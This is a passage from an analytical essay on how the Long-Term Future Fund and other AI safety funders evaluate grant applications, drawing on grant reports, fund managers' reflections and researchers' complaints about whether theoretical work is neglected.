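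So the fund can support work it cannot evaluate directly, and for longer than usual. But Kosoy had references, a reputation and a co-funder, which an unknown mathematician with an equally good theory would lack. This fits the prediction that reputation matters more for theory.

References also helped applicants who proposed experiments. Thomas Larsen evaluated a $167,480 application from four researchers who wanted to extend a method for detecting what a language model represents as true. None of the four had an established research record, and Larsen found their ideas reasonable but not amazing. He became "a lot more excited" because of strong references, including one from Colin Burns, whose paper the team was building on. Here, though, Larsen could also assess the ideas himself, and he discussed which of the proposed extensions were most promising and why the method would probably fail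 if developers trained a model against it.

Habryka backed grants to Alexander Turner although he had never been very excited by Turner's main research directions, which included formal theorems about when AI systems seek power. He thought the grants were probably among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected from an approach he thought would be fruitless. Habryka argued that it was more important to reward results that showed him to be partly wrong than results he was already sure about. This reasoning does little for first-time applicants, who have no earlier results to surprise a manager.

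### Independent years, laboratories and interviews

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 in 2021 for a year of independent research, part of it on a formal definition of goal-directedness. Adam Gleave, who evaluated the grant, wrote in the fund's report that he set a fairly high bar for long independent projects because it is hard to be productive alone. That would be a good reason for caution even if he could judge every project perfectly.

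Gleave made an exception because Shimi had a PhD, was struggling to find a job at an organisation during the pandemic, and had about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. Gleave also liked a literature review that Shimi had published. Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's papers in another area of computer science had only six citations in total. He did not know that area well enough to judge the papers, so he relied mostly on the newer alignment writing. The clear literature review therefore made a theoretical project easier for him to assess.

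The same report describes a grant of up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing at David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge. This is ordinary infrastructure funding. A student there confirmed to Gleave that the lab had only about two graphics processors per student, which limited the experiments people could run. Gleave also reviewed a list of prospective students and found several strong ones.

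The money was unrestricted, so Krueger could use it for a student the fund would not have chosen. Gleave accepted that risk because Krueger needed to make quick offers and had a strong incentive to recruit well, and because he saw no clear reason to think the fund was better than Krueger at evaluating students. The fund judged one person and left the remaining judgements to him. A fund with little time for evaluation can support many projects this way, but the approach works best with people who already have a faculty post and a list of publications.

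Gleave thought the largest benefit might be indirect, from bringing in academics who had no connection to the existing alignment community, but he called this one of the more uncertain benefits. He concluded that the grant "(barely)" passed the bar on its expected short-term impact alone. The fund expected to get up to $120,000 back from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so its own share could have been as little as $80,000.

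AXRP, Daniel Filan's series of long interviews with alignment researchers, received $5,280 in 2021 and $23,544 in 2023. An interview series produces no research results, and its influence on other people's work is hard to trace. Asya Bergal nevertheless found the grants easy to justify, which suggests that shared resources are not hard to evaluate when the evaluator uses them. She had listened to or read several episodes, thought the questions were good, and had found that informal talks helped her understand research better than papers did. Each episode had 200 to 400 downloads. By the second application, she was so inclined to approve it that she did not look closely at the listener survey Filan had sent.

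The clearest sign in the records of the preference that critics describe is a $195,000 grant to start Leap Laboratories, an interpretability organisation. Matthew Gray, a fund manager, recommended it mainly because of the founder's earlier research. He added that the grant illustrated a main benefit of interpretability, which is "grounded in a way that makes it easy to verify and replicate". However, Gray was talking about how easily other scientists can check a result, which is a scientific virtue, and not about saving himself time. The grant was also for a new organisation, which critics expect the fund to avoid.

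### Projects close to the bar

The fund did not publish its rejections. The nearest substitute is its 2023 appeal to donors, which sorts hypothetical grants by how much money the fund would need to raise before it supported them. If the fund preferred safe experiments, short empirical projects should get money first and theoretical ones last.

The order in which the Long-Term Future Fund would support its example grants only partly follows how easy they are to evaluate. On a budget of only $100,000, it would support three, including a $55,000 stipend for a theoretical computer science graduate to spend a year looking independently for new ways in which advanced models fail. A year of interpretability research by someone with a machine learning PhD ($120,000) is in the next budget tier. The agent foundations grant is much further down, but in the same tier as a small empirical grant of $11,000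 for human ratings in a comparison of training methods.

Support services rank low. The $7.5 million tier includes project management training for organisations ($10,000) and communications training for professionals ($58,000), alongside agent foundations. The lowest tier, $10 million, includes further study and a trip to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly useful. Each tier has only three to five examples, and the fund warned that it had said little about the applicants, who strongly affect real decisions.

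Zhang also described a typical borderline application. A student or recent graduate from a leading university wants to spend some months on independent research, and a mentor is excited about the project but the fund's managers are not. The applicant has shown interest and above-average but not exceptional ability. More dedication, a better track record or signs of unusual talent would help. These are all facts about the applicant, which suggests that for junior applicants the choice between theory and experiment often matters less than whether the fund has evidence of their ability.

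A later list from the Long-Term Future Fund has nine invented grants that it narrowly accepted or rejected, without saying which. Four are for technical AI research:

- six months on whether language models can tell what situation they are in ($60,000)
- a benchmark for goal-directed behaviour ($65,000)
- weekend work on replacing parts of a network with readable programs ($6,000)
- three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems will behave ($175,000).

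All four involve testing AI models, and none is primarily mathematical. The PhD shows that the fund at least seriously considered multi-year grants.

Theory may be absent from this list because noisy evaluation kept most of it well below a high bar, or because few theorists applied. The fund told applicants not to copy the projects in its higher tiers, because doing so would not improve their chances, but some surely used the lists as a guide anyway.

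### Missing applications and private grants

The most important missing data is about applicants. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund approved 159 of the 672 applications left after initial rejections, but they do not break either figure down by type of research. The seven conceptual grants could have come from about 30 applications, if these succeeded at the average rate of 23.7%, or from, say, 100, if only 7% succeeded. The first case would suggest that few theorists apply, and the second that the fund rejects them unusually often.

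The records also don't show how good the rejected work was. To find out, someone would have to follow up rejected applicants and compare what they later produced with the work of grantees who had similar scores. For theory, this could take many years. The comparison would also have to allow for the possibility that rejected applicants may have produced less simply because they lacked funding.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) round, the managers gave out $95,500 of about $120,000 because they lacked time to evaluate many applications they considered promising. The fund's report does not identify these applications, so we can't tell whether they were harder to judge than the funded ones.

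Legal constraints also affected which grants the fund would consider. Its last head, Caleb Parikh, wrote in the post announcing the fund's closure that grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy were often legally complex for the charity that housed the fund. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and over the years he found himself adjusting what he would consider to suit the charity. This discouraged grants to individuals, which small funders supposedly find easiest, so the fund made many of them despite the extra administrative work.

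The public descriptions are also biased, because applicants usually wrote them. A theorist who expects the fund to want concrete results may emphasise them. For instance, the description of Wentworth's $200,000 grant mentions using products as a feedback mechanism to connect theory with practice. The count treats that grant as conceptual, but it could easily have classed a similarly described grant to a less well-known theorist as empirical or unclear.

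The fund withholds details of a moderate number of grants for privacy reasons. In the later period, 25 grantees, who received $790,251 in total, asked the fund to withhold their names, but their projects are still listed. Another 13 grants are missing entirely and made up about 10% of the money. In the earlier period, the 52 missing grants made up 16% of all grants and about 12% of the money. Work that could be dangerous if published, or that is close to policy, may be more common among the missing grants.

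Managers wrote detailed explanations for only a small minority of the listed grants, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the examples they highlight are unlikely to be representative. The fund also showed its reports to grantees before publication, so managers may have left out some of their harsher doubts. No comparable explanations exist for rejections, so the public records wouldn't show it if a manager had turned down a theorist because the proposal was too hard to follow.

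## What grantmakers say about how they decide

The LTFF's public records don't include reasons for its rejections, so the managers' accounts are the best available evidence of why they turned projects down. Several managers have written candidly about this, but they disagree about what limited the fund. One thinks that a lack of time led it to favour familiar people and small projects. The fund's last head worries more about grantmakers who lack deep knowledge of the work they judge.

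### More applications and less discussion

Asya Bergal published *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* in August 2023, when she was about to step down as chair. She wrote that managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, and that this might already be falling. The fund asked for at least five hours, but in practice people worked less. Applications roughly quadrupled between 2020 and the year to March 2023, and grants rose even faster, from 34 to 263.

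The fund approved about 16% of applications in 2020 and 30% in the later period, so the managers evidently didn't reject everything they lacked time to study. But money was more plentiful for much of the later period, and a fund with a low bar can take chances on projects it hasn't examined closely.

Discussion among the managers suffered more. Bergal wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", in which managers mostly evaluated applications alone. When somebody asked in Zhang's September 2023 thread which grants the managers disagreed about most, one manager replied that they had been too overwhelmed to discuss grants much, so disagreements had little chance to come up.

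This weakens the protection the fund's voting rule gave to unusual proposals. The rule let one enthusiastic manager get a project funded even when colleagues were neutral, but if only one manager reads an application closely, that manager has to be the enthusiastic one. If a theorist's proposal goes to someone who can't follow it, nobody else on the fund is there to argue for it. The fund often assigned similar grants to the same person, which would have reduced this risk.

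The median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but the mean over a longer period was 54 days, so some applicants waited far longer than most. Bergal did not break these figures down by type of project, but she was pushing managers to prioritise applications that "look particularly promising at a quick glance". That is a reasonable way to handle a backlog, but it means applicants get faster answers when their projects' merits are easy to see. Applicants who need an income may take another job while they wait.

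Bergal stressed that her criticisms were mostly about applicants' experience, and that she had no particular reason to think the quality of the fund's decisions had declined. Her account is good evidence that evaluators were short of time, but not that this distorted their choices.

### Familiar people and small budgets

Rebecca Kagan, the former manager who told Bergal that new organisations and novel plans took especially long to evaluate, argued that time pressure distorted the fund's decisions. She wrote that managers had very little time and support "but a fair amount of power". They relied heavily on personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, so people they already knew were much more likely to get money. She said the fund found it easy to support effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities in which many people worry about AI, and was less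 likely to notice promising outsiders. Kagan considered this a common problem in effective altruist organisations, but thought that time pressure made it particularly severe at the LTFF.

Kagan left because of her duties on the board of the fund's host charity. She stayed away because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Her disillusionment may make her remember the worst cases most clearly, but she also had less reason than a serving manager to defend the fund's decisions.

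Other managers had already made the same point about organisations. In a question session held by the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), Oliver Habryka said the fund could not check a growing organisation's results well enough to justify giving it $1 million a year, or even $500,000. Another manager wanted the fund to work closely with about 10% of applicants, especially organisations that would depend on it for much of their budget, but it lacked the capacity. In around a third of those cases, the fund had said no because the organisation's direction did not excite it, though a more involved donor might have found the project worthwhile. Taken literally, that is about 3% of all applications, the closest any manager came to counting the projects lost for lack of staff.

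Habryka also preferred funding individuals for reasons unrelated to ease of evaluation. Individuals had fewer other places to apply, and three organisations at $500,000 a year would have used up almost the whole budget. He added that judging organisations takes somewhat different skills, which he thought the managers would learn if grants to organisations became more important.

The fund's support for insiders also has more than one explanation. A manager in the 2023 thread looked at how about 200 applicants had heard of the fund and estimated that 50 to 60% heard through the effective altruism community. The fund would therefore have supported many insiders even if it had read every application without knowing who wrote it. Kagan claims that insiders also had better odds. Testing that would require separate acceptance rates for known and unknown applicants, which the fund has not published.

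The reasons Bergal gave in the 2020 session for rejecting applications partly support Kagan. She rejected some projects that would have been good if done exceptionally well, because the applicant had no track record in the area and no referee she trusted could vouch for them. More often, she thought the project would do too little for the long-term future even if it went well, a conclusion that a better-informed evaluator might also have reached.

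### Rough comparisons instead of calculations

Fund managers rarely calculated a grant's value. In the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one manager guessed that the fund made back-of-the-envelope calculations for 5 to 20% of grants. Another had estimated the value of whole classes of grant, such as independent research or websites, and used rough rules for individual cases.

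A third manager compared each project with an imagined grant that was barely worth making. If a project cost three times as much as the imagined grant, the manager asked whether three such grants would do more good. This method probably works best for familiar kinds of project. Someone who has read fifty interpretability proposals has a good idea of what a borderline one looks like, but there may be nothing similar to compare a new mathematical theory with.

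The Long-Term Future Fund's scoring could have worked against projects that were unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if they did. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, managers generally tried to estimate the probability that a grant reached the bar, and did not explicitly track its expected cost-effectiveness. Suppose a theoretical research project has a 5% chance of being worth 40 units and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is 2 units, well above a bar of 0.8, but a manager who scored it on its 5% chance of exceeding the bar would reject it. The managers may instead have estimated the probability that a project's expected value was high enough, in which case this project could score well.

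One manager described reasoning much like that of the careful evaluator in the model of noisy evaluation. They told the 2020 session that most projects probably do little for the long-term future, so they needed significant evidence that a grant was worthwhile. They acknowledged that their decisions look much like those of a risk-averse person who starts out more optimistic. A manager who thinks this way will turn down many hard-to-judge projects even without a bias against them.

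However, uncertainty did not always count against an applicant. Habryka approved $22,000 to support meetups for readers of a blog, although he was confused about what relationship the fund should have with such groups. He wrote that he hadn't resolved this and mostly just went ahead because the grant was fairly small. Small grants may therefore give hard-to-judge projects an advantage, since a mistake loses little money.

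In 2020 a fund manager gave ease of evaluation as a reason to like a grant. They were excited about grants the fund was unusually well placed to judge, for example because one of its managers was already an expert in the area, because they thought other donors were less likely to make those grants. This preference could help or hurt theoretical research, depending on who the managers are. The same manager was also keen to fund speculative research that didn't fit neatly into an existing discipline.

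### Projects that ACX Grants could not assess

Another small funder, ACX Grants, has said that it turned some applicants down because it could not evaluate their projects. It is run by the blogger Scott Alexander and supports work on everything from genetically engineered corn to AI policy. In 2025 it received 654 applications and funded 42, about 6%. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Scott Alexander (2025) told the other 612 applicants that many had great ideas, and that he had sometimes not funded them because his team "couldn’t evaluate them at the level of depth" needed to feel comfortable. He also mentioned conflicts of interest, lack of money and projects that didn't suit his approach to grantmaking, but didn't say how many applications he rejected for each reason.

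The statement directly supports the idea that a project can be refused a grant because it is hard to judge. It doesn't show that the rejected projects were better than the funded ones, because a team that couldn't assess an idea properly can't have known it was great.

More volunteers might not have helped. About 100 people offered to evaluate or advise, but Alexander's team never called on them because no grant clearly matched their expertise. The experts he did use reviewed projects that were already shortlisted, so a proposal had to look promising before they saw it.

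Alexander wrote that he often likes proposals for software to detect fabricated data but doesn't always expect them to lead to anything. Markus Englund stood out because he had already built his tool, scanned 92 papers and found irregularities in five. He received $50,000. An experimenter can often produce a first result like this before applying, while a theorist may have only a line of reasoning that somebody needs to check.

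The public list of ACX Grants includes at least two grants for experiments on language models, but none for mathematical work on alignment. One grant gave $15,000 to train models to report how they make decisions, and another gave $50,000 to measure their political and other biases. This is only weak evidence that ACX Grants disfavours theory, because it is a general programme and some of its grants are secret.

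### Donors, lawyers and reputation

Grantmakers also have to justify their choices to other people. Many people had criticised the LTFF's more surprising grants of April 2019, and in the 2020 session a questioner suspected that the fund was now choosing grants that would look sensible to informed donors at first glance. One manager agreed that there had been pressure towards lower-risk grants, and thought it had "reduced the expected value of the fund by a lot". Another said they would vote in much the same way if the money were their own, but saw real advantages in grants that outsiders can understand, because they make it easier to hold a fund to account and attract more donations.

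Even with unlimited staff, a fund's managers could reject an obscure project they fully understood because they could not explain it to donors. The head of EA Funds at the time considered splitting the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) into one fund for easily explained grants and another that relied on the managers' judgement.

Caleb Parikh described related constraints when he announced the Long-Term Future Fund's closure in 2026. Legal work had made him adjust which grants he would consider, and some of the grants he found most exciting carried reputational risks for the host charity and for effective altruism generally. He thought it was reasonable for the charity to weigh those risks, but he didn't want to keep making that trade-off himself. Legally awkward or controversial projects are not necessarily hard to evaluate, so these constraints could have shaped the fund's choices without favouring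 experiments over theory.

### The defence of part-time grantmakers

Linchuan Zhang argued in late 2024 that the fund supported work that other funders would not. It would read any proposal with a plausible case for being very good for the long-term future, and it had funded some very strange ones. Zhang said other funders often had no interest in a new area, or took six months to two years to start funding it. Zhang added that the fund's part-time managers always included several people who knew AI safety well, usually with some who worked in the field.

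Both could be right, because Zhang was comparing the fund with other funders, while Kagan was comparing it with what it could have done with more staff. Zhang's examples of new areas were information security and AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be trying to cause harm. Neither is mainly mathematical theory, so a fund can be willing to support new areas like these and still find abstract work hard to judge.

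Zhang also expected to make fewer grants to beginners, because other programmes had begun to help them, and more to people who already had some training and could do useful research straight away. He pointed to MATS, where more than two thirds of each cohort usually applied to the fund, many with competitive applications. Such applicants are comparatively easy to judge, but Zhang's reason would justify the change even if all applicants were equally easy to assess.

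In 2026, donors were looking for ways to give away billions of dollars from AI company employees, and many people concluded that the field needed more grantmakers. Parikh didn't think a shortage of evaluators' time was the largest obstacle to spending this money well. He wanted the field to get better at noticing important considerations that others underrate and acting on them quickly.

He doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop this ability. Full-time grantmakers spend relatively little time building organisations or doing technical work. Unless they have many years of earlier experience, they rarely understand any area deeply, so they struggle to gain confidence in promising ideas that others overlook or consider low status. They also find it hard to change direction, partly because of commitments they have made to the community. The LTFF therefore relied largely on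 people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded.

If Parikh is right, replacing part-time researchers with full-time administrators could make a fund more conventional. But his argument was about the best use of billions of dollars, and he acknowledged that dedicated staff help a great deal with many small grants, which were the LTFF's specialty. Practitioners also have biases. A researcher who has spent years on one approach may underrate a rival approach despite understanding it well enough to judge it.

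### Too little time or too little expertise

Kagan and Parikh recommended nearly opposite kinds of grantmaker. Kagan wanted the fund to hire people with "more time and less expertise". She thought a fair number of people could do the job well with enough support, but noted that she had never done the hiring herself.

The fund had tried appointing managers whom Bergal considered less strong, and she was unhappy with the results. In her reply to another commenter, she wrote that weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject a grant she thought would be really good, or overlooked a serious drawback. She often could not tell how much to trust their summaries, so she read the whole application herself. The time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been on the fund. Inexperienced managers therefore took up more of her time when, as chair,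 she was already holding up decisions.

SoGive, a much smaller grantmaker, had a better experience with junior staff. One of its staff wrote that junior people could settle many decisions with common sense and general knowledge of effective altruism, and that senior colleagues rarely wanted to revive an application that a junior colleague had rejected. This could mean that the juniors judged well, or that the seniors seldom looked closely at the applications the juniors rejected. An LTFF manager said that SoGive had only 26 applicants and doubted that its method would work for about 1,000.

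The shortages of time and expertise probably affect different projects. A capable generalist with enough time can interview a stranger, call referees or go through a new organisation's budget, and these are the cases Kagan was most worried about. Extra time helps less when the evaluator does not understand the proposal, because a generalist who has misunderstood the mathematics may just repeat the mistake on further reading.

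The managers' remarks about abstract work mostly suggest that they lacked the expertise to judge it. In the 2023 thread, one manager wrote that they were confused about how anyone could know whether a person was making substantive progress in metaphilosophy. The questioner suggested using one's own philosophical judgement or deferring to other people's, and said the lack of a more objective method was a major reason for studying the subject. Habryka had similar difficulty with Vanessa Kosoy's mathematics.

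So if small funders neglect conceptual research, hiring more generalists would probably help less than finding a few people who can understand it. Such people are scarce and mostly want to do research. Bergal said the fund had particular trouble recruiting managers in technical alignment, and she wasn't convinced that people doing good research should take on the extra work.

### Mistakes that managers could not see

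Managers know how many hours they worked and who read each application, and their accounts largely agree on both. They are less able to say why they rejected a project. Someone who finds a theoretical proposal unconvincing may not know whether the idea is weak or they have failed to understand it.

They also got little feedback on rejections. A manager said in 2020 that they knew of no project the fund had passed on that later turned out to be really good. But the manager hadn't checked systematically, and said they would hear only about projects someone else had funded. If a theorist gave up after a rejection, the fund would never learn what the work might have achieved. The same manager said that about twice as many people complained that the fund took too much risk as too little, but warned that these people might not be typical of its donors.

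The fund did not routinely record predictions that it could later compare with results. Habryka had tried forecasting in his work on LessWrong, the discussion site he runs, and found that writing a useful set of forecasts took at least five to ten hours, more than many managers spent on the fund in a week.

Another manager suggested an easier test: looking back at grants on which the managers' scores had differed widely. If those grants did unusually well, the fund should rely more on one person's enthusiasm and less on agreement. The test only works if several managers score the same application, which had become less common by 2023.

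## What researchers say about funding and ambition

Researchers know things that managers rarely see, such as which projects they gave up before applying and what they did after a rejection. Most of their public accounts come from online discussions. Many are about Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy in older comments), so they are better evidence on whether funders neglect hard-to-judge research than on whether part-time evaluation causes that neglect.

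### Braun's complaint

In May 2026, interpretability researcher Dan Braun wrote on the discussion site LessWrong that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". He was mostly thanking people who had pursued ambitious directions without much money or recognition. He later explained in the discussion that ambitious proposals typically lack good short-term milestones, which makes them very hard to evaluate. He thought this was probably true of any research field, and he didn't know whether AI safety grantmakers could easily fix it.

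Braun used "ambitious work" to mean attempts to solve fundamental problems whose solutions would greatly improve people's ability to control AI. His examples were agent foundations, the theory of deep learning, Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI and some mechanistic interpretability. He counted applying sparse autoencoders to a new problem as incremental.

An ambitious project can be experimental. Braun's team, for example, studies how to split a network's parameters into meaningful components. When the team used toy models, most runs took less than an hour and the measures of success were fairly concrete. After it moved to real models, runs took more than three hours and the measures became less clear. An experimental project can evidently become harder to judge as it gets closer to the systems people care about.

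Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, didn't really agree with the complaint about funding. He did agree about jobs, because many of them are at AI companies, which push people towards problems that matter to the company now. He also thought LessWrong readers were "too enthusiastic and credulous about novel ambitious research directions", and couldn't think of any such direction that he wanted the community to encourage more strongly.

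Shlegeris was glad that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit known for theory, had done its work. But he thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because its researchers could have done something more useful. He also suspected that the research was worse because it seemed ambitious.

If he is right about interpretability, funders helped an overambitious programme to grow. About half of the 42 empirical grants in the LTFF's last detailed report were for interpretability. A programme with a very distant goal can still consist of six-month projects that each produce a paper, so a funder may support the programme without having to judge whether its overall direction makes sense.

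Someone replied that Byrnes did have funding. Braun agreed that all the directions he had listed had some. Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving could quickly think of about $40 million in recent grants for mathematical safety research. But Braun still expected that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by joining a company lab and doing less ambitious safety work. Most of that pay gap would remain even if a fund accepted every good theoretical proposal.

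Braun acknowledged that the two men also disagreed about the value of ambitious research. If agent foundations has low expected value, a well-informed funder should give it little money. Another commenter said that ambitious projects face a higher bar and that this seemed reasonable, since they are harder to do well and the people who propose them tend to have less experience. None of the participants gave acceptance rates or compared the results of ambitious and incremental grants, so the exchange mostly shows that experienced researchers disagree about how much theory a good funder would support.

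### Who could judge an ambitious proposal?

Braun said that leading interpretability researchers could handle far more questions about funding proposals than they get, and he expected the same in other areas. He admitted he knew little about current grantmakers. If he is right, funders could easily improve some decisions by asking several specialists to read one or two proposals each.

A second commenter doubted that enough suitable specialists exist. They thought only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate many ambitious proposals, even with substantial effort. In their view, those people often have strong opinions that make them sceptical of other people's approaches, and would rather do their own research. The commenter would want grant advice from the same 10 to 20 people they wished were doing everything else. They put their confidence at 80%, but had never been present for a funding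 decision on a project outside mainstream machine learning.

Both could be right about different areas. Interpretability has many experienced researchers, some of whom probably have time to review proposals, but agent foundations has few experienced researchers. In that case, consulting specialists more often would mainly improve decisions about work that funders already judge fairly well. It might even reduce support for unusual theory if the available specialists were as sceptical as Shlegeris.

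Training new evaluators is also difficult. MATS, the mentoring programme, tried hard to teach "research taste", the ability to tell which problems and approaches are promising. One participant in the discussion thought this had failed because nobody had good enough feedback to tell whether people's taste was improving. Another said instead that it had gone worse than hoped, partly for the same reason.

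### Guaranteed safe AI

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want to use mathematical proofs to show that AI systems, or the software they write, meet precise specifications. Quinn Dougherty wrote in *January-February 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the field's reception from funders was "not even lukewarm". Open Philanthropy was not interested, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund was not taking part, although some people behind the field's main position papers were involved in the fund's S-Process. Dougherty named two exceptions, the British government's research agency ARIA and the Future of Life Institute, and thought the field shouldn't complain when it had these two.

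This case doesn't fit a simple preference for results that are easy to check. The finished proofs are unusually easy to check because a computer can verify them line by line, but it is much harder to judge whether the specification describes the real world well enough for the proofs to matter.

Responding to a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Dougherty accepted two of its main points. Proving things about a trained network is impractical for anything but toy problems, and the gap between the specification and the world is a serious weakness. Dougherty's own version of the agenda avoids the first problem by treating the AI as a black box and using it to help verify other software. The speaker, Zac, replied that he had no strong opinion on the overall level of funding, but would favour projects that extend existing practice because he thought they were much more likely to succeed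 than attempts to build a new paradigm. An evaluator who shared this opinion would turn down many of these proposals even after fully understanding them.

The LTFF, the small part-time fund, was more welcoming than Dougherty's account of the large professional one suggests. In their review of 2024, the organisers of the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly series whose speakers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, thanked the LTFF for six months of support. A seminar series is cheap and easy to assess, though, so this grant doesn't show that the fund would have paid for years of research on the subject.

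A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected to calling the field vaporware, since its founding papers were recent and ARIA was already funding many projects. In one 2025 call, ARIA asked teams to spend 12 months working out what their software needed to do, with minimal prototyping. Few applicants could have justified such a plan to a fund that wanted results in six months.

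### Theorists who take other jobs

One LessWrong commenter wrote that Open Philanthropy was buying progress from academics who did not deeply understand the alignment problem, because it could "assess with relative ease" what they produced. The commenter said that promising people who would have preferred theory were therefore doing work they could tell would not matter, "because that's where the jobs are", and reported recently meeting two people who had partly burned out as a result.

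This is second-hand evidence about two unnamed people. The complaint is about a funder with full-time staff, so if it is correct, switching from part-time to full-time managers would not solve the problem. Much of the argument depends on the commenter's view that nobody can safely hand alignment research to AI systems until theorists have worked out what to ask them. A funder who disagreed would give theory a lower priority even if it were easy to evaluate.

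Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical safety work for a year or two. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised to find few excellent projects ready to start. These accounts may describe the same problem. A search for missed opportunities would probably overlook a theorist who has taken a job at an AI company, because that person has no project ready to start.

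Money was also scarce for a while. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* dated the shortage to the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX had given out a lot of money with a low bar, so people had started more projects than the remaining funders could support. A theorist who lost funding then may have lost it because of this general shortage.

Some theorists think well of private funders. John Wentworth, who received the LTFF's $200,000 grant, argued in a discussion of public funding that alignment funders had generally understood the problem well enough to pick out useful work. He expected government money to attract many useless projects, and feared that a field focused on problems with quick feedback "will end up ignoring the most dangerous things". His favourable view of these funders may partly reflect his own success as an applicant.

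A commenter who disagreed with Wentworth had talked with funders and said that most of their decisions seemed to rest on superficial markers, and that they rarely went deep into technical details. The commenter preferred secure academic posts and gave French mathematics as an example. France has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the United States, and the commenter credited its many permanent, publicly funded positions. France's success has other possible causes, including a long mathematical tradition, but the example shows that a funder can support theory for decades without assessing each project.

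### Living on short grants

In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a researcher who quit in 2020 describes their attempts to get funding. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had helped them get nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. They then applied to the LTFF and to the EA Foundation Fund, another small grantmaker, but both rejected their applications. They knew of no other promising funder, and of no alignment organisation that would hire them to work remotely.

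The researcher had settled on $5,000 a month, which sounds like a lot to a student but is low for a software developer. Out of this they had to pay their own social insurance, take time off to do their accounts, and save for periods without a grant. The LTFF rejected most applications in 2020, so this rejection is weak evidence of what it thought of the researcher's topic. But the account does show that a researcher who lives on grants may have no other source of funding when two small funds reject them.

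Figures that Zsolt Kelly Bene collected in a comment on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* suggest that many people depend on a series of short positions. Straight after MATS, 63% of past participants applied for money to work independently for at least four more months. In 2024, those who wanted to join the programme's extension had to find an outside grant, typically from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy.

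MATS followed up one group of 18 people five months after their extension. About six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three had jobs at established organisations and three were unemployed. In a separate dataset of 647 people who had completed at least one of nine AI safety fellowships, about a fifth had done more than one. Kelly Bene compares doing several fellowships to being a postdoc, except that postdoc contracts usually last years, while many of these programmes last about three months.

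These figures show how often people move, but not whether having to reapply led anyone to change topic. Another commenter thought independent alignment researchers still found it considerably easier to get money than people doing many other kinds of independent, non-commercial research. Many PhD programmes accept fewer than 10% of applicants, and often expect students to teach or find outside grants.

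### The case of Apart Research

Apart Research, one of the LTFF's largest infrastructure grantees, ran a public fundraising campaign in 2025 after the fund declined to renew its support. One of Apart's leaders said that the manager who handled the new application rated it second highest, but that the LTFF rejected it because the request was too large for a fund short of money.

If so, the manager evaluated the project and liked it but still could not get it funded. Shared organisations may therefore miss out on funding because they cost more than a stipend, even when a fund can judge them well. But Apart is the only source for the rating, and it was asking for donations at the time, so it had an incentive to describe its rejection favourably.

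Apart's leader also said that money for specific research projects was quite generous and easy to find, but only about three funders would pay for bringing new people into the field. The organisation could have raised more by focusing on agendas that funders were already advertising for, but it wanted to explore neglected ones. It decided instead to present itself through more personal stories, which a 200-word limit had left little room for in an earlier application, and to spend more time in San Francisco and London, where it could answer funders' doubts in person.

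Grantmakers were quite excited whenever Apart managed to have a longer conversation with them. If that is typical, more evaluation time would help organisations like Apart. It would help those far from funders more than those nearby, who already get these conversations.

### Too much research and too little advocacy

A critic who ran the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, complained that AI safety funders support too much academic-style research. The critic estimates that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and argues that good policy ideas already exist but few people are turning them into bills or persuading politicians to pass them. The critic also counted four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate on the funders' grantmaking teams. Such teams may be more comfortable with research, see its merits more easily, and be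 friends with some of the researchers.

If funders prefer governance papers to advocacy, ease of evaluation is unlikely to be the reason. One critic points out that nobody knows how to tell whether a governance paper succeeded, because citations are weak evidence that it made a catastrophe less likely. Advocates produce results that a funder can count, such as meetings with officials and amendments to bills. Funders who still prefer papers are probably favouring what they know. Evaluators with a background in mathematics might likewise favour mathematical theory, even if other people found it hard to follow.

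The critic proposes a written scoring guide. In an earlier job assessing homelessness services, they used one that awarded, for example, up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as promised. A similar guide would make it harder for grantmakers to favour friends or familiar kinds of work. But theoretical work could score poorly, because most of the points would go to outcomes measurable within the grant period. The critic would let grantmakers override the total if they explained why.

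The head counts depend on how one person classified people's careers, and the critic led an organisation that relied on some of these funders. However, the critic sent the five largest funders an advance copy and says none of their corrections affected the main point.

A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, who admitted to being biased, was astonished that the respondents seemed almost indifferent between making American AI policy 5% better and having 13 more technical AI academics. The commenter thought the respondents were massively overrating the alignment community relative to the US government.

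Oliver Habryka has blamed Open Philanthropy's choices on its fear of controversy. He wrote that it might no longer want to fund any organisation he had been excited about, and that it avoided policy work even slightly right of centre. He called this partly speculative and later added several exceptions. His own organisation was among those he said it would not fund.

In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser rejected much of the charge about policy. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's main donor had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but that the boundary was far from where Habryka had put it. He added that his team had looked for such projects for years and found too few promising ones, and that money was not the main constraint.

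### What surveys can add

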